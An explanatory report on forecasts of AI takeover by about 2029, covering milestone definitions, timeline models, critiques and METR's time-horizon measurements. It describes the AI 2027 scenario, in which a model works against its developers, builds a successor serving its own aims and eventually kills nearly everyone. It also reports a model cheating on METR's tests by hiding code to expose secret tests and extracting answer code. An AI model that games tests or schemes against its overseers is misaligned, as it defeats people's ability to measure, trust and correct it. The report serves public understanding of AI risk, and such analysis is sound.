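# Forecasts of AI takeover by about 2029, and how to judge whether it is too late to intervene

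## What a forecast of AI takeover by 2029 claims

In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano opened the first of his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The 2029 date in the present debate comes from this sentence, since three years from the lecture is November 2029. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours reprinted the lecture as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that helped make ChatGPT possible. He headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke only for himself. Others dispute the warning. Mother Jones reported that many premises behind such arguments remain "hotly contested", and that even most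 of the people who fear a takeover think it is more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

An AI takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over the world against the wishes of humans, who cannot take it back. Christiano described AI systems that pursue goals and are in control the way humans are now. He said that if he, an audience member or Donald Trump tried to stop them, it would be about as effective as one person trying to stop the US military. He gave no number for "high risk". He said any percentage is a subjective opinion, because nobody has a quantitative model of the event or a set of similar past cases to estimate a rate from.

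A forecast of AI takeover by 2029 includes an event, a time window, a vague probability, and usually an assumption about what governments and companies will do in the meantime. People who repeat the forecast tend to mention only the year.

### Six different events

The blogger TheZvi, reviewing reactions to that month's forecasts, complained that people were giving dates for different events. Six come up most often. The first three definitions below come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo founded. The last three follow TheZvi's list fairly closely.

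1. Automated coder (AC). An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets this test.
2. Superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Coding skill is not enough for this. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) adds "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.
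3. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so that it could automate all white-collar work.
4. Point of no return. This is the last moment at which a given kind of intervention could still substantially reduce the risk. Nobody need notice it at the time.
5. Visible takeover. AI systems are plainly in charge, and everyone can see it.
6. Human extinction.

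The sequence usually runs from AI capability to takeover to human extinction, but nothing guarantees that order. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warned that companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the aims they intend, and that letting such a system build its own successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. If they are right, the point of no return could come before TED-AI. Extinction may also never follow a takeover. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after, but he counts a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if everyone lives. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) likewise allows for outcomes in which humanity survives but is permanently marginalised.

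For an example of how the dates get muddled, take two forecasts from the second half of 2026. In August, as Lifland and colleagues recall, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November Christiano saw a high risk of takeover by late 2029. Put "2029" in a headline above both and the two men appear to agree. But Kokotajlo's event is a staffing choice inside one company, and Christiano's is the end of human rule. A reader could accept the first forecast in full and think the second event will never happen. (Even the windows differ. "Before 2029" runs out on the last day of 2028, more than ten months before Christiano's three years are up.)

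Even people who know the subject well can confuse loss of control with extinction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel opened a debate on 27 November by describing Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he thought humans would probably lose control in a couple of years unless the AI companies slowed down substantially, not that everyone would probably be dead by then (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Earlier that month, his colleague Eli Lifland had written that humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months", and readers asked what he meant. In an exchange that TheZvi reproduces, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for extinction and others for something like a gradual loss of influence.

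Forecasts of human extinction often extend beyond 2029. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports two other views alongside Christiano's warning. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term. Neither view confirms or contradicts Christiano's, because neither is about takeover by 2029.

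"Superintelligence" is also ambiguous, because writers use it for several items on the list. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 participants, defines it as AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level, and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans. The statement warns that other authors use non-equivalent definitions. TheZvi applies "superintelligence" even to a system that can only automate AI research.

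### Loss of control, and the intelligence explosion

Official documents more often use the term "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. A takeover is the most extreme form. The definition goes back to the first International AI Safety Report, a review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tightened it, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, sets a much lower bar, requiring only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A single model in one data centre could meet that definition without an AI takeover, so a forecast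 of "loss of control" needs to state which definition it uses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that writers on the subject usually have takeover by capable AI systems in mind and often do not explain what being in control would consist of.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is one way the early milestones might lead to the later ones. AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with people doing less and less of the work. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains the mechanism. A company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round also leaves less time to check that the new model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor.

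An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement compresses many years of AI progress into months or a few years. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who doubts that one is close, gave Patel the example of ten years of progress in six months. Recursive self-improvement does not have to cause an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If that effect outweighs the gain from better AI researchers, progress slows again. Some of the simulations behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others the explosion stalls until more computing power is available.

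### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined milestone. It is best expressed as a probability distribution over many years, but most reports give only one date. That date is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have happened. A forecaster whose median is 2029 therefore also sees a 50% chance that it will happen after 2029 or never.

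The mode is the most likely year, and it can fall well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031, with the remaining 49% spread over later decades. The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. The median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%.

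Real forecasts have this lopsided shape because there is a limit to how soon something can happen but hardly any limit to how late. At the end of 2025, Lifland's distribution for full automation of coding in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 50% date is five years after the 10% date but more than fifty years before the 90% date.

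In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. A scenario needs specific dates, and they used their modal year, the one they thought most likely. Their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added to the page in November 2025. When the group published longer timelines that winter, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, mistakenly compared the old mode with a new median, as the forecasters explain in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*. The Croatian site tportal ran the headline *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?"). The forecasters had moved their dates back, but the mistaken comparison made the change look bigger than it was.

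Medians also shift quickly. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had previously moved their forecasts later, were moving them earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

A forecast can also be conditional on what people do, which means it gives the chance of an event provided that they act in a certain way. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments halted frontier development next spring and no such system appeared, that would not show the forecast was wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

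Christiano's best-known figure is also conditional. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower because he does not expect development to go that fast, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high with realistic policy responses. He gave no deadline for this estimate, so it is wrong to report it as a 50% chance of takeover by 2029. For comparison, Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

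Calculating an overall risk from a conditional one requires an estimate of how likely the condition is. For illustration, if the chance of takeover is 50% at full speed and 10% with a serious slowdown, and the chance of full speed is 40% and of a slowdown 60%, then the overall chance of takeover is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. Two people who agree on every technical question could therefore still give very different overall risks if only one of them trusts governments to act.

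### Why a capability date is not a takeover date

Most of the careful forecasting concerns the first three milestones. A date for TED-AI gives a date for takeover only if the systems' aims conflict with ours, they can seize control, and people fail to stop them. Christiano's lectures roughly follow this division. The first covers why AI systems might try to take over, the second why they might succeed, and the third what people could do to prevent it.

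In *AI 2027*, the best-known short timeline, the arrival of superintelligence does not settle what happens to humans. Scott Alexander, one of its writers, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that AI in the scenario passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. In one ending, tportal reports, AI destroys humanity, but not until mid-2030. In the other, which starts from roughly the same premises, the developers slow down and the outcome is far better.

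*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (TheZvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that, without any slowdown, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is the probability that such a system exists, which is easy to confuse with the probability that it overthrows the government. The second probability cannot be higher than the first if an overthrow requires such a system.

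The probabilities of the conditions multiply. If someone gives 90% to the capability arriving in time, and 90% to each of the three further conditions given the ones before it, the chance of takeover is about 66%. At 60% for each, it is about 13%, so moderate disagreement at every step is enough to separate alarm from mild concern. But this calculation covers only one route. A system could fall short of top experts at many tasks and still be good enough at hacking or persuasion to seize power, and any such route adds to the total chance of takeover.

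Critics of the November forecasts dispute different parts of them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts the dates forecast for AI capabilities, because AI systems do worse on real work inside companies than on the tests that forecasters extrapolate. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) questions the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI. He notes that an AI that excels at AI research may still lack data from other fields, and evidence that AI research is speeding up has no bearing on whether that obstacle exists. Erdil gives an intelligence explosion only a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and he and Kokotajlo also disagree about how well AI systems would treat humans once the systems were far more capable.

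## Scenarios and mathematical models of AI automating its own research

The most widely quoted dates for AI automating its own research come from one small group, the AI Futures Project. It has published a scenario of how this might happen and a series of mathematical models that estimate when the steps would occur.

### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains its AI systems mainly to do AI research, hoping to stay ahead of its competitors, including a Chinese company, DeepCent. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. By September it has a superhuman AI researcher, and around the end of 2027 it has superintelligence.

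The story splits in two in October 2027. OpenBrain's staff have found signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. Somebody leaks this to the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, they keep using it for fear of losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, people hand the new system more and more of the economy and the armed forces, and in mid-2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside safety researchers and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in charge, though in practice only a very small number of them.

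The takeover becomes visible in 2030, but the decision that leads to it comes in October 2027. Anyone who treated the takeover date as the deadline for preventing it would be more than two and a half years late.

A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 will almost certainly not come true as written, because each added detail could turn out differently. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true but sees value in working through a specific case. He also says the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile case for speed, so about four in five possible futures would be slower.

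Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on a 2021 blog post that forecast the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten calls it very nearly right but lists some misses. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, when the post had predicted mid-2024. AI beat humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022 instead of 2025. Some events therefore came one and a half to three years early even though the forecast got the broad course right, and the present debate covers only three years.

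In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that real progress had run at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, depending on which measures are counted and how they are averaged. The scenario's mid-2026 chapter was most wrong about China. It predicted that the government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize computing power, which had not happened as far as the group could tell. Naam is more critical, arguing that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of research task that AI can do in real companies.

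### How the AI Futures Model arrives at a date

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a three-stage simulation. Its central quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the software improvements that let the same computing power achieve more.

In stage one, the forecasters estimate when an automated coder will arrive. They start from the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research nonprofit, measures this on software tasks, and the horizon has been doubling every few months. The forecasters guess what horizon an automated coder would need and count the doublings required to reach it. For example, suppose an AI succeeds at one-hour tasks 80% of the time, and an automated coder must succeed at the same rate on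 tasks of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Getting there takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at four months each. If the requirement is three working years, it takes about 50 months.

The model then adjusts this projection. It slows progress because computing power, investment and staff cannot keep growing at recent rates forever, and speeds it up because AI itself helps with research. The forecasters also think later doublings will come more easily than earlier ones, because an AI that beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

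An automated coder makes experiments quicker to set up, but someone still has to choose the experiments and learn from them. Stage two therefore covers the period in which the AI's skill at these tasks, called research taste, improves to match that of the best human researcher. This stage is short if the AI's taste is already good when coding becomes fully automatic, and longer if the company lacks the computing power to run all the experiments its AI can now write.

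Stage three runs from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. The group defines superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The simulation mostly tracks skill at AI research. The forecasters' dates for TED-AI depend on converting that skill into an estimate of general ability, a step they describe as very rough.

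Most of the model's inputs are uncertain, so the forecasters give each input a range, run the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges, and count the share of runs in which a milestone has arrived by a given date. Data support only some of the inputs, and they call the rest "intuitive guesses".

Each forecaster then adjusts the output by hand. In December 2025 Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He adjusted the later stages to go faster. The simulation gave a 43% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within three years, and he raised it to 60%, mostly because the model leaves out what AI might do for chip-making and the wider economy.

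By August 2026, AI Futures Project had become less confident in its starting point, conceding that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which it gave the most weight, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

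A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one, which is zero when AI provides no help, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The date is sensitive to the inputs. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound on present uplift, because a METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x. If uplift starts at 1.04x and his other two numbers stay the same, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030. If uplift is 2x but doubles every 3.5 months, a rate the group derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it arrives in November 2027.

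All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took that as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is a weak reason for confidence because the same people chose the inputs to every method, and they admit in a footnote that they may have unconsciously leaned towards dates they already believed. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he settled on his own uplift figures.

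### When does each improvement make the next one faster?

Stage three leads to an explosion only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new improvements slows it down.

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, and let R be all the research input so far. Let r be the number of times S doubles when R doubles once, so S is proportional to R^r. To double S, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r). To double S again, they have to multiply R by the same factor, but R is already 2^(1/r) times as large, so the second doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the first.

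Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the amount of research it does per month grows in step with S. Throughout the second doubling, S is twice what it was at the same stage of the first, so the work goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress keeps speeding up. At r = 1.2 the factor is about 0.89, so each doubling is about 11% shorter than the last. At r = 0.7 it is about 1.35, so each is about 35% longer. The difference compounds. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take a little over three years at r = 1.2 and nearly 27 years at r = 0.7. (Taken literally, r = 1.2 gives infinitely many doublings in under five years. The formula has to break down somewhere before that, for example when software gets close to the best that is physically possible.)

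The assumption that research keeps pace with software is generous, because experiments need computing power. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting. Suppose that when S doubles, research per month grows only by a factor of 2^a, with a below 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before, and progress speeds up only if a × r is above 1. With r = 1.2 and a = 0.5, each doubling takes about 26% longer than the last, so progress slows even though r is above 1.

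Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) generalize this product in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They represent AI progress as a network of feedback loops and show that net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%, so a and r are both elasticities. Their rough calculation in September 2026 suggested that the loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they seem to be strengthening. They also allow for AI that improves at the benchmarks used in AI research but not at other valuable work, in which case a real acceleration on the benchmarks could leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged.

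A toy model by the forecasting researcher Tom Davidson is much more alarming. According to Lifland and colleagues, it predicts superintelligence in around a year, which would put a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027. This assumes a software-only singularity, in which better software produces ever-faster doublings without additional computing power. The two results could both be right, because Davidson's date assumes that the feedback is strong enough for this to happen, while Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether it is.

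The AI Futures Model handles the same problem through research taste. Its doublings get faster if AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good ideas. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, because the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. They get harder to find even at r = 1.2, where each doubling takes nearly 1.8 times as much research as the one before.

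### titotal's critique of the first timeline model

The timeline model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 relied heavily on a superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, even before counting any help from AI with research. titotal (2025) criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. He is a computational physicist and says he is no expert on AI, but the model was only about 300 lines of code, which he knew how to read.

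Much of his criticism concerns that curve, and a small calculation shows why it matters. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings will be finished within 50 months. An AI will therefore reach any given horizon within 50 months, whether it starts with a horizon of one hour or one second. The choice of curve sets the latest possible date, and measurements of what AI can do today hardly affect it.

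Others had noticed the problem. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier trial of the simulation with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero because it looked suspicious, but still defends the use of imperfect models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely a model has to match past data, and says titotal sometimes asked for too close a match.

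Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it came out, and he released an updated model in June 2025. titotal thought the update was an improvement but said most of his objections still stood. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters answered that they had never told people to trust the model completely and that they used other evidence themselves. They argued that intuition, or "vibes", is better with a model than without one.

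titotal had the better of the argument about the curve. The group still expects later doublings to come more easily, but in August 2026 AI Futures Project counted the disagreement over this among the "huge weaknesses" of dating an automated coder by time horizon. That doesn't make 2027 the wrong year, since a bad calculation can land near the right answer. titotal's own advice was to look for plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and to avoid actions that could backfire badly if the forecast turned out wrong.

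Earlier models of this type erred in the opposite direction. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, who estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparison with the brain. In 2023 Davidson added recursive self-improvement to it, which moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. By 2025 even 2043 seemed late, mostly because of how fast the ordinary inputs had grown, since AI improving itself had barely begun to have any effect. AI Futures Project notes that computing power and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

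### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly since *AI 2027*. Each row of the table names its milestone, because the group has changed which one it emphasises. Lifland's August figure comes from a post of his that TheZvi quotes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (somewhat stronger than an automated coder) | Model: 2027 to 2028. Lifland's own median: 2030 | AI Futures Project |
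| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated coder | Medians: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 | AI Futures Project, AI Futures Project |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | AI Futures Project |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Halstead: 60% by January 2030 | AI Futures Project |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029. Lifland: median about 2030 | Lifland and colleagues, *Quickly, There’s No Time* |
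| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters: likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |

AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates in December 2025, and says this was due more to rebuilding its model than to new evidence. Much of the change came from the new model's lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

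New measurements did matter in April 2026. METR had released a revised test on which time horizons grew faster, and new AI systems continued that faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that he did so because a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That judgement alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate.

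The August dates moved only slightly, but the group clarified what it was forecasting. Until then, some forecasters had assumed nobody would slow AI down, while their supplementary notes implied that they were allowing for slowdowns. Since August, every date has been conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible, so a small part of any difference from the earlier rows may come from this change.

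### The November 2026 update

On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x, meaning that the use of AI in research by itself makes capability improve 1.7 times as fast as it did historically. (One way to get this figure is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74.) By that measure the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though three months earlier the same group had thought it was behind. The forecasters published within five days, warned that the post might contain errors, and called for a pause.

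A 1.7x acceleration in overall progress is a much bigger change than making every researcher 1.7 times as productive, because researchers are only one input. If they work faster but computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, progress speeds up by much less than they do.

The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would first exist. One method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score.

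| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress continues and does not accelerate | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the inputs |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keep shifting as they have | Late 2027 |
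| Uplift per ECI point | Each further point on the index adds more to research speed than the last | December 2027, or July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier |
| Davidson's toy model | A software-only singularity happens | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulation runs that match 1.7x in November 2026 count | Median of February 2027 |

The results agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because the methods share inputs. Several use METR's estimate directly, and others use Anthropic's own reports of how far it has automated its work. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early. The forecasters say that self-reports may be too optimistic, but that the dates could also be too late, since most of the simple methods leave out the further speed-up that automation would bring.

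The filtered model does include that speed-up, but it bases its forecasts on a small fraction of the simulation runs. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7x or more by November, so filtering discards over 96% of his runs. The remaining runs may have reached the right number for the wrong reasons. In the median remaining run, AI had already matched a median human researcher's taste by September 2026, which people can test. In August, Halstead had mentioned preliminary results that put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with verifiable answers. The forecast dates moved later when the forecasters kept only runs that also matched an acceleration of 1.2x in May, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than the growth in most of the runs that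 passed the original filter.

Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's inputs and structure to find out why it had given so little weight to what METR reported. They called the analysis highly preliminary and came to no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns AI coding just short of the automated-coder level. That fits the model's history, because the December 2025 rebuild had moved the dates later partly by assuming that AI gives research less of a boost before coding is fully automatic, and METR's estimate suggests a large boost at that stage.

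The other possibility is that the model was fine and the 1.7x figure is wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall figure from 1.3x to 3x. Tadepalli adds that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a major cause, but not for experiments. He cites a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which experimental computing power growing at twice its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. If the overall figure is 2x, removing that effect leaves about 1.6x to explain, which is close to the number that surprised the forecasters. If the overall figure is 1.3x, it leaves about 1.05x, which would hardly be a surprise.

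People who read the same evidence also disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and there was still nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### How precise are these models?

Lifland's median for fully automated coding went from 2030 (for the slightly harder superhuman coder) to 2032 and back to mid-2030 within a year. His median for a superhuman AI researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 after a single report. A method whose central date can move by three years in three months can't distinguish 2027 from 2029, so the exact month in any of these forecasts deserves very little weight.

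The full distributions have held up better than the medians. If an automated coder arrives in late 2027, it will be early but well within Lifland's December 2025 range. If METR is right, the under-4% chance given to a 1.7x acceleration is a more serious error, because the forecast was for only three months ahead.

The dates moved later in December because the forecasters assumed a smaller boost from AI before full automation, and they moved earlier in November because METR reported a larger one. Averaging the two forecasts would not reveal how large that boost is. Researchers need to measure it and find out whether it grows as AI systems improve.

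## Measured trends in what AI systems can do

Most forecasts so far start from a measured trend, usually in METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen quickly, but researchers disagree about whether the pace has increased recently and how much either measure reveals about the work AI companies want to automate.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts by timing skilled people on its software tasks. Training a simple classifier takes about 45 minutes, for example, and training a robust image model about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR then runs each AI system about eight times on every task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the last step, which fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve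 is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance that the AI succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply that each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about a third. Extending the same curve puts the 95% horizon at about two minutes, although a curve fitted mostly to longer tasks is a poor guide to such short ones.

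Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all, and that it covers only software. His reliability objection is right about the length of tasks AI can complete, but it affects the growth rate less, because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. If the 80% horizon (the length of task AI completes 80% of the time) stays about ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, it will reach any given length a little over three doublings later, or about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

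In METR's measurements, a 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take 12 hours for a skilled programmer who is new to the project. An AI may finish them in a fraction of that time. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that an expert in the particular field may be as much as ten times faster than such a programmer.

### The readings so far

The 50% horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. It rose to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

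METR's confidence interval for that 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR originally estimated about 14.5 hours but lowered the figure in March after finding a mistake in how it fitted the curve, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came next, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Its 80% horizon was about four hours on the chart that Naam reproduces. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had named the 80% horizon in advance as a figure to watch, and had expected about six hours. Four hours was less than he expected, but about four times his figure for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

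Estimates of the doubling time depend on where the trend starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision of the test, estimated 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with about seven months for the original trend from 2019. Metavert's estimate after the March correction is 129 days for models released since 2023 (95% confidence interval: 104 to 158 days).

### Why the test fails for the strongest systems

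To find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the AI usually fails. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take a human 16 hours or more. If an AI completes most of those, the length METR is looking for lies beyond the end of the data, and the fitted curve's estimate of it depends largely on the AI's results on shorter tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated". Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artifact.

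METR can write longer tasks, but it has to pay people to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on each. This would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

Cheating makes the long tasks even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. Depending on how METR treated such runs, the 50% horizon came out anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270, The Decoder reports. Those figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year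 and a half of progress at four months a doubling. METR considered neither reliable, though it did not believe that the model was far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to approve METR's post before it came out.)

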